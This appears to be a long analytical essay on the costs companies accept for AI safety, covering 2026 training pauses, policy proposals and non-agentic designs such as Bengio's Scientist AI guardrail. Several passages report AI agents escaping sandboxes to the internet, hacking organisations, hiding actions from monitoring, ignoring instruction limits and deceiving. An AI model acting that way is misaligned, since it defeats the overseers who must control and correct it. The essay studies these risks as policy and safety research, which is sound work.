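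On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. They found several flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

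The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests. The delay had no announced end, and it is hard to count as a pure sacrifice for safety, since businesses don't want an agent that ignores its limits.

In August, after its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted this second delay. Staff moved to security work instead and fixed more than 18,000 problems in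 the company's internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic had already accepted a longer delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding its Mythos model back from February to June. Anthropic was therefore holding back its best model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. Its new policy still allowed this because the company was ahead of its competitors.

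If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a delay of t years is equivalent to multiplying the compute a company needs by 15^t. These are the results if all progress had stopped for the whole period:

| Delay | What prompted it | Length | Equivalent training overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks | 11% |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | 11 days | 9% |
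| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident | At least 6 weeks | 37% |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | Fear of misuse, mainly for hacking | About 4 months | 150% |

The delays set the companies back by less than their full length, because the companies carried on with other work. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, and Anthropic could use Mythos internally while customers waited. A non-agentic design with a threefold overhead in training would set a developer back 4.9 months, longer than any of these delays.

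Only the hold on Mythos was as long as the three-to-six-month delay that Christiano had forecast for significant but subtle risks. But it delayed only one company's release, while Christiano was forecasting a delay in AI as a whole.

Anthropic's delay is also difficult to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its filing for the public share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did delay something. But it kept releasing products, with new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

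### Letting outsiders in

As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators could check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. They could also verify for rivals that a company had slowed down, and most plans for shared restraint depend on that verification.

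Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and in October Anthropic reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This supported Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He has found that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

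In a pilot review, this access helped METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, find a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired the weaknesses in its main safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October.

Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and giving full access is expensive and annoying. The money involved must be small for companies of this size, so the shortfall is modest evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises.

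### Calls for shared restraint

Besides inspectors, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Their governments would then seek an agreement with China. He calls this "pacing the frontier", which doesn't mean stopping development. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes checkpoints he has suggested, in which a model that reached a certain capability could not advance until its developer showed it was safe.

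Competition law can obstruct an industry agreement even when every company wants one, because a promise among competitors to hold back their products can look like an illegal cartel. The companies would therefore need the government's help, and Amodei has asked for limited exemptions from the law.

Several rivals publicly supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Altman and Hassabis backed the proposal too, while President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

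Public support didn't stop the companies from competing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single company could therefore spend only a few months on safety before losing its lead. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could spend 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up, a delay equivalent to a fourfold to 15-fold overhead. Coordination within one country could therefore make room for some designs with quite high overheads, though no country has tried it on this scale.

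Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, independent audits and board oversight. The accord sets no common limit on what they may build. Many of the companies already had similar controls, so the main new burden is letting in outside auditors.

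A few days later Trump created a task force with 120 days to recommend what the government should do. Its chair, Jay Clayton, says companies are responsible when their systems hack somebody. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering a legal duty to report incidents, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. But Clayton also says the government shouldn't hold developers back. Mandatory reporting would be useful and cheap, much like the state laws.

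The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). American officials expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but none of these measures requires either country to slow its AI development.

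Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same week, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The talks gave some hope of an agreement on frontier AI, but neither country had yet offered a major concession.

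### Amodei's waiting period

At the end of November Amodei proposed the most demanding American rule of the year. He wants Congress to stop companies from using a new frontier model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Companies could still use the model for safety research. The wait would give people time to study each model before companies used it to build its successor.

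Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

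Even these figures overstate the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that gave up that help completely for 14 days would therefore lose about 7 days' worth of work, and it would lose less if it kept using the previous model.

A 90-day wait would restrict how companies use their best models much more than a 14-day wait. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every three months. With a 14-day wait, its capability researchers couldn't use the newest model about 15 percent of the time. With a 90-day wait, they could almost never use it. A company that adopted the longer wait alone could fall steadily behind one that didn't.

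Anthropic chose a short wait for itself and asked for a long one for everyone. That makes sense if a wait is easier to bear when rivals share it, but a company might do the same if it wanted credit for a rule that Congress was unlikely to pass. Amodei does at least oppose using a federal law to block stricter state laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz reports with approval.

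### What moved the companies

Incidents seem to have influenced companies most. No law required OpenAI to stop training in August or September, but it stopped within days or weeks of discovering a problem. Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace of AI partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because of how much AI was already helping to build its successors. No incident at Anthropic prompted its later delay, but the delay followed a frightening one at a rival.

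These responses were also partly commercial. OpenAI has to work with other companies after its agents have hacked them, and it has contacted more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company might pause to avoid lawsuits, lost customers or new laws without being willing to sacrifice much for the general good. Still, its motive matters little to everyone else, provided that it stops for long enough.

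Law has mainly changed what companies publish. The weaker rules may have made stronger ones easier to introduce, since a government that receives incident reports will notice sooner when something goes wrong. Fear of future laws probably also influenced the companies, though its effect can't be separated from that of their fear of incidents.

Rivals pushed companies both toward and away from safety measures. Competition helps explain OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy change, but OpenAI also matched Anthropic's offer on evaluators within days. Matching the offer cost little, and refusing would have been embarrassing. Rivals have been much slower to match Anthropic's delay, which costs more.

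The pauses are strong evidence against the view that companies will never make a noticeable sacrifice for safety. They are much weaker evidence against Christiano's moderate position, because he always expected society to give up some efficiency, and the companies mostly gave up a few weeks.

### Whether any rule has favoured non-agentic AI

No major law has required frontier developers to build predictors or oracles instead of agents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers based on their computing power and revenue. If the same company trained an oracle and an agent with 2 × 10^26 operations each, it would have the same basic duties for both. The White House Accord, the US–China talks and the companies' pauses would not have made building the oracle a better business decision either.

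The EU's rules for high-risk uses come closest, because they exempt some systems that only do a narrow task or prepare information for a person who makes the decision. A program that ranks job applicants and rejects most of them would normally have to meet the full requirements, while one that only checks that their files are complete could be exempt. The exemption gives companies a reason to choose a more limited tool, although it doesn't apply if the system builds profiles of individual people. A system whose advice strongly influences the decision may not qualify, and a very capable oracle probably wouldn't count as a narrow tool.

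The postponement has delayed both the requirements and this advantage. If the full requirements cost $1 million to meet, a company that builds the narrower tool in 2026 gains nothing from the exemption until the requirements take effect.

Governments have gone further with weapons. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had also agreed not to launch any major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

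Two rivals accepted this restriction on agents in a field where speed can matter a great deal. But generals have their own reasons to keep control of major operations, so the two countries may be giving up very little. The evidence would be stronger if either country kept a person in charge of a system such as missile defence, where waiting for approval could lose a battle. Bessent didn't describe any way for either country to check what the other was doing.

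### Why small costs say little about large ones

A company that accepts a safety tax of 10 percent shows that it was willing to accept at least that much, but not whether it would have accepted 50 percent. Most of the record from 2023 to 2026 is about safety taxes that companies would be expected to accept even by someone who firmly believes safety techniques must be competitive.

Seeing whether companies comply with one burdensome rule would teach us much more than seeing whether they comply with ten easy ones. Suppose one person thinks companies comply with an easy rule 99 percent of the time, and another thinks 95 percent. If companies comply ten times in a row, someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should put the chance that the first person is right at only about 60 percent. Now suppose the two people put the chance that companies would comply with a rule that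 halved their systems' performance at 60 percent and 10 percent. If companies complied once, the undecided person's estimate should rise from 50 to about 86 percent.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he might have signed an equally expensive bill with a different scope. He also made his decision before AI agents had attacked anyone. If the agents had done billions of dollars of damage in July 2026, Congress might have accepted costs it wouldn't consider now.

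Large costs can also differ from small ones in how long they last. After an 11-day pause, OpenAI could go back to building the same agents. A company that gave up agents permanently would keep losing sales, and its customers, employees and investors could keep pressing it to reverse the decision. Cotton-Barratt's distinction between the height of a safety tax and its duration matters here because most of the taxes companies have accepted were short, and the few permanent ones, such as OpenAI's monitoring, are fairly low.

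If Congress made Amodei's waiting period law and Chinese developers then began to catch up, that would be a more revealing test than anything the companies have done so far. Legislators would have to decide whether to keep a rule that was visibly shrinking American companies' lead. Their decision still wouldn't show whether they would accept a ban on agents, because the companies could sell as many agents as they liked during the waiting period.

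## How the disagreement selects among non-agentic research programmes

No government has made it more profitable to build a predictor than an agent, so researchers who design non-agentic AI have to guess which limitations developers will accept by the time a design is ready. If they expect fierce competition, they have a reason to make the design as useful as an agent, or to offer it as an addition to one. They can settle for a design that does less if they expect a treaty, or a careful developer with a long lead.

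### Designs meant to match agents

Christiano applied his own standard of competitiveness strictly. In iterated amplification, copies of an AI help a person supervise the next version. This restricts how a system learns but hardly restricts what it may do afterwards, so the finished system could compete for the same jobs as any other agent. Christiano gave up most of the limits that make an oracle reassuring and relied on supervision to keep the system trying to do what people want. If the extra burden became negligible, as he hoped, developers could take it on without coordinating.

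In 2018 he tested the method with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei on five small problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A short program stood in for the person and broke each question into easier ones. The AI learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers, and only modestly more slowly than with ordinary training. This suggests the tax could be low, but these problems divide neatly into parts, and a question such as whether a new drug is safe may not.

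Drexler expected non-agentic AI to carry no competitive disadvantage. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task. One of those tasks is building new services, so the collection could keep improving without any single system that pursues long-term goals. Drexler thought developers had little commercial reason to build a unified agent instead, so ordinary customers would pay for the safer arrangement.

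Gwern expects customers to prefer the agent. The market so far partly supports each view, since companies sell agents that call many separate tools but decide which ones to call. Drexler's work produced a forecast and some design principles more than a system to test, which makes sense if industry was going to build the services anyway.

### Designs with a narrower job

Researchers who study oracles usually accept a large loss of performance. They worry, among other things, that an oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the reader. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by erasing a random share of the answers before anyone reads them. Operators reward the oracle only for erased answers, based on how well they match what later happens, so it can't increase its reward by manipulating readers. But if operators erase one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only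 1 percent of its answers. Erasing half would let it learn faster, but users would lose half the answers.

A task-limited system may act, but only to finish one bounded job. Its developer would need either a long lead over rivals or an agreement with them, as in Dai's story of the pivotal tool. Few companies have had a reason to build such systems, and most of the work on them has been theoretical.

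In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues explored a cheaper option, which was to use a language model purely as a predictor. They would give it a context whose most likely continuation is useful, such as the opening of a paper by an excellent alignment researcher. Training would cost little extra, because companies already train such models. The output would be at most slightly better than what people could write, but they thought this might be enough for alignment research.

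A model asked for a brilliant paper from the future may predict that an AI wrote it. If it assigns a 30 percent probability to AI authorship, about three answers in ten will imitate an AI, possibly a misaligned one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested prompts that describe circumstances in which a human author is more likely. This gets harder as AI writes more of the world's text, so the method would become less safe over time even if nobody changed the model.

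Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a different kind of tax. Engineers write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen. An AI system then proposes a plan, and a verifier checks a proof that the plan meets the specification, or that the chance of failure is below a set limit. Writing the model and the specification takes the most effort. It may require a great deal of engineering for a telecommunications network, and it may be impossible for an assistant that deals with people.

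Bengio co-authored the proposal but has since come to doubt that it can cover much of life. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said nobody can write a formula that identifies harm in domains involving people and society.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for much of this research through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme originally planned to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check what other systems did, and to prove its commercial value in fields such as telecommunications and supply chains. In 2025 ARIA shifted its emphasis from building specialised AI to making modelling and proof tools that any capable AI could use, because general-purpose models were improving quickly at mathematics and programming. This lowers the programme's costs, since companies pay to develop the AI. Progress in general-purpose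 models explains the change better than any new view about coordination.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio's Scientist AI shows the influence of competition more clearly, because he has kept its central component but changed what he wants to build around it. In the original 2025 design, one part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would help scientists with their research and act as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

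In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent is about to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause harm, and a separate program blocks it if the estimate is too high. The company keeps its agent and loses only the blocked actions and the resources spent on checking. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one part of a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls, so the total burden would be higher.

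Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was developing the guardrail first because companies are much more likely to adopt an addition to their existing systems than a new way of building them. He thinks leading companies have the money to try something different, but that competition takes up all their attention. He is in effect following Christiano's advice about competitiveness, at least in deciding what to build first.

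Even as an addition, a guardrail can disrupt an agent's work. Bengio wants it to block an action when the danger is uncertain. If an agent needs 200 actions to finish a job and the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 63 percent of jobs at least once. At 0.05 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse ordinary traffic, it will interrupt about 10 percent. LawZero will therefore need a very low false-alarm rate if it wants companies to use the guardrail voluntarily.

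### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio also wants to build an agent. In the interview, he acknowledged that the world is demanding agents and said he could turn an honest predictor into one by asking it which action would probably achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal. A separate program would carry out the best action that passed the guardrail.

A clever agent might find actions that the guardrail wrongly considers safe, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Bengio proposes using the same neural network to choose actions and judge harm, and training both abilities together. The developer could then avoid training the agent to exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain. This is harder to do with another company's agent, because LawZero doesn't control how that company trains it.

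Bengio also answers Gwern's argument that agents learn more because they can run experiments. He says a good predictor can estimate how much information an experiment would provide, so an agent built on top of it could choose informative experiments while the guardrail ruled out harmful ones. But this adds agency to the system, so if it works, Scientist AI will compete with agents partly by becoming an agent itself.

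### The July 2026 safety case

LawZero's mathematical argument covers the predictor but not the agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is very unlikely to give the predictor goals of its own.

LawZero's method begins by labelling the text used to train the system. It would label "the earth is flat" as something a particular person wrote, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. The predictor must then estimate the probability that the earth is flat, along with the probability of other explanations for why someone would write that, such as belonging to a group that believes it. Verified statements, including mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs, get a different label. Users can later ask questions in the form used for verified statements and get an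 estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what someone would say.

The training process also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people read its answers. Bengio thinks earlier proposals for oracles went wrong by assuming that developers would reward an oracle for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle could get more reward by making the world easier to predict, even if that meant killing everyone.

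The main result is an upper limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C could be a billion, the formula gives no useful limit.

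Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many false reassurances that fit together, and few predictors would produce them by accident. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a full-scale system.

The argument also depends on developers choosing the data and the predictor's starting assumptions without trying to steer its conclusions. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through malicious prompts, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the predictor. Leaving out honest mistakes is a serious gap for a guardrail, since an agent could do great damage by taking an action that the predictor had failed to recognise as dangerous.

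Coordination faces two practical difficulties. Bengio and colleagues list what the data-labelling stage must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also concede that it is hard to tell from a system's answers whether its training was consequence-invariant, so a regulator that wanted to favour such systems would probably need inspectors inside the company to watch the training.

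LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of predictors, a perfectly accurate adviser may lose business to an agent that does the work itself.

### What Scientist AI would cost

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said he didn't expect Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data, so it would benefit from most of the improvements that other companies make. He expected it to be more capable, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn causes that still hold when circumstances change. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made their models better. Bengio replied that the companies didn't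 yet understand the method, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics.

Wiblin suggested that building a guardrail predictor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the compute needed, and Bengio agreed. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling the compute needed for training is equivalent to a 3.1-month delay. Bengio added that the guardrail might need less compute than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But when he launched LawZero, he said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A guardrail built with less compute might therefore miss the most dangerous actions.

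Companies could reduce the training cost by sharing a guardrail. If five companies each spend $1 billion on an agent and share a predictor that also costs $1 billion, each pays an extra 20 percent instead of 100 percent. Running costs are harder to share. A full-sized predictor that checked every action might double them. Bengio and colleagues recommend averaging the predictor's estimates over several possible explanations to improve its reasoning, which would add more. A cheap first check like the one in Anthropic's classifiers could reduce the increase to something over 10 percent.

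LawZero plans to measure its method's effect on capability in two ways. It will train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, and it will give larger existing models extra training with the new method. The extra training is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee and makes it hard to tell how much the method itself reduces capability. Bengio says that most of the freely available models his team has tried score worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those tests.

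### Who is paying for it

Bengio hopes that a successful small model will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a large one. LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and Bengio thought a full-scale model would cost billions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, computing equipment and an office in Berlin. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The total is a little over US$200 million, at most about a tenth of the cost of a US$2 billion model.

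LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. Two governments are now its largest funders, so it may find government pressure harder to resist than market pressure.

The governments had reasons besides safety. The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, called Scientist AI an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents, but he and his Canadian counterparts also emphasised technological independence, and one of them mentioned jobs. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already listed LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, and it was largely about depending less on foreign technology. A country that is far behind in building agents gives up little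 by backing something else. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might back an alternative for the same reason, and Bengio thought this was plausible.

### Whether it will arrive in time

Wiblin notes in his introduction to the interview that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so quickly and costs so much to match. Suppose LawZero needs two years to build a guardrail good enough for today's agents. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the agents in use by then will have had 225 times as much of it as today's. LawZero could copy the software improvements, which account for a factor of about 9, but it would still need 25 times as much computing power as it had planned.

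Bengio's main reply is that he can release the system in stages. A rough guardrail, perhaps made by retraining an existing model, could reduce some risks and allow time to build a better version. The rough version would lack the mathematical guarantee that distinguishes his approach from the monitors companies already use. It could still be useful as an independent check, because companies sometimes use a model to monitor copies of itself, and the copies might share hidden goals.

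Bengio also argues that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so rejecting a promising method just because it might fail would be irrational. That is a good reason to fund Scientist AI, but it also applies to many other promising methods and doesn't make this one arrive sooner. In his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more but lacked time and people.

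### Why Bengio still wants coordination

Bengio wants treaties as well as Scientist AI, although someone who was sure that Scientist AI would be safer and more capable than other AI might not bother with treaties. He points out that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and that people could use a perfectly honest system to build a dictatorship. He now considers a dangerous concentration of power more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent loss of control.

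In the 80,000 Hours interview, he proposed a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate other countries, and share the benefits. It might begin with a coalition of democracies and later include everyone. Members would need ways to check on one another, so he also wants governments to pay for research on verification. He thinks a competitive safe design would make all this easier, because governments now fear that strict rules would give their rivals an advantage. Carlsmith makes a similar point about substitutes, though he doesn't require them to be as good as the original.

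Bengio's public appeals became more urgent after the summer's incidents. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the agents' behaviour to how companies train them and called for effective governance and a different training method. In the October letter, he said that the world needed to slow down but that he didn't expect sufficient regulation in time. A few days later he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). He has good reason to make the design competitive, because he doubts that regulation will be sufficient in time, and to keep asking for regulation, because he also doubts LawZero's schedule.

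### The programmes compared

The table gives the tax each programme's supporters expect. Nobody has measured it for a full-scale version of any of them.

| Programme | Expected tax | Need for coordination | Need for a lead | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A shrinking share of total cost | Low | Low | Small experiments and related work on supervision |
| Oracles and task-limited systems | Large loss of performance | High without a lead | High without coordination | Mostly theory |
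| AI services | None | Low | None | Separate tools are common, but agents often direct them |
| Conditioned predictive models | Little extra training, but roughly human-level output | High if rivals build stronger agents | Some without coordination | Mostly theory |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Expensive modelling and specifications | Low in narrow fields, high elsewhere | Low in narrow fields | ARIA is funding tools |
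| Scientist AI, guardrail | Up to twice the training compute | Helpful for adoption | Low if companies share it | Safety case published, no full-scale system |
| Scientist AI, agent | None, or better performance | Needed against misuse and holdouts | None if it is competitive | Early research |

### What else explains researchers' choices

The designs with the largest expected tax have mostly not been built, while Scientist AI, whose founder expects almost no tax, has attracted support from two governments. This is consistent with beliefs about competition steering research. But researchers seeking funding also have a reason to promise a low tax, whatever they believe about treaties.

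Developers' priorities point in the same direction. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts with the question of what research AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. Its suggestions include testing models, reading their internal activity, monitoring them and supervising systems smarter than people. None is a non-agentic replacement for today's models, although Anthropic says the list isn't comprehensive. One suggestion, using AI assistants to improve the supervision of later AI, closely resembles iterated amplification.

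However, usefulness to a developer isn't the same as a low safety tax. Researchers can test a monitor on an existing model this month, but they would have to build a new kind of predictor before learning much about it. The models available at the time have shaped non-agentic research too. Early work on oracles focused on containing a superintelligence that nobody knew how to build, and interest in conditioning predictors grew once language models could write useful text.

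Researchers have also rejected or changed designs because of technical doubts. Someone who expects strong coordination might still reject conditioned predictors because the predictors could imitate a misaligned AI, or reject guaranteed safe AI because nobody can specify harm. Anthropic warns in its list that a monitor might collude with the model it watches, which gives researchers a reason to work on an independent predictor even if cost is no concern.

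Many safety researchers have another reason to prefer improving existing systems, which Wiblin put to Bengio. If simple fixes can reduce the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent, they are worth four times as much as a perfect design that removes the last 10 points. This argument would hold even if the perfect design cost nothing. It fails if the simple fixes stop working on more capable systems, which Bengio expects.

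Not all funders favour competitive methods. The British-led alignment project that the Government of Canada (2025) joined offered grants of up to C$1.8 million, access to computing power, and private venture capital for commercial alignment solutions. Investors will presumably want a product that companies will buy, but a grant or free computing time could support an expensive design with no customers. The Gates Foundation's grant to LawZero in August 2025 paid for work on safety tests and algorithms, and LawZero (2025) presented Scientist AI as a possible aid to drug discovery, for which a system that never acts on its own may be good enough.

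Bengio's decision to extend his predictor into an agent is the best evidence that beliefs about competition can change a design. He cited the demand for agents as a reason, while also calling for treaties. But eight months of new mathematical work had also convinced him that the extension could be safe. Without that work, he might have had only the guardrail, despite the same commercial pressure.
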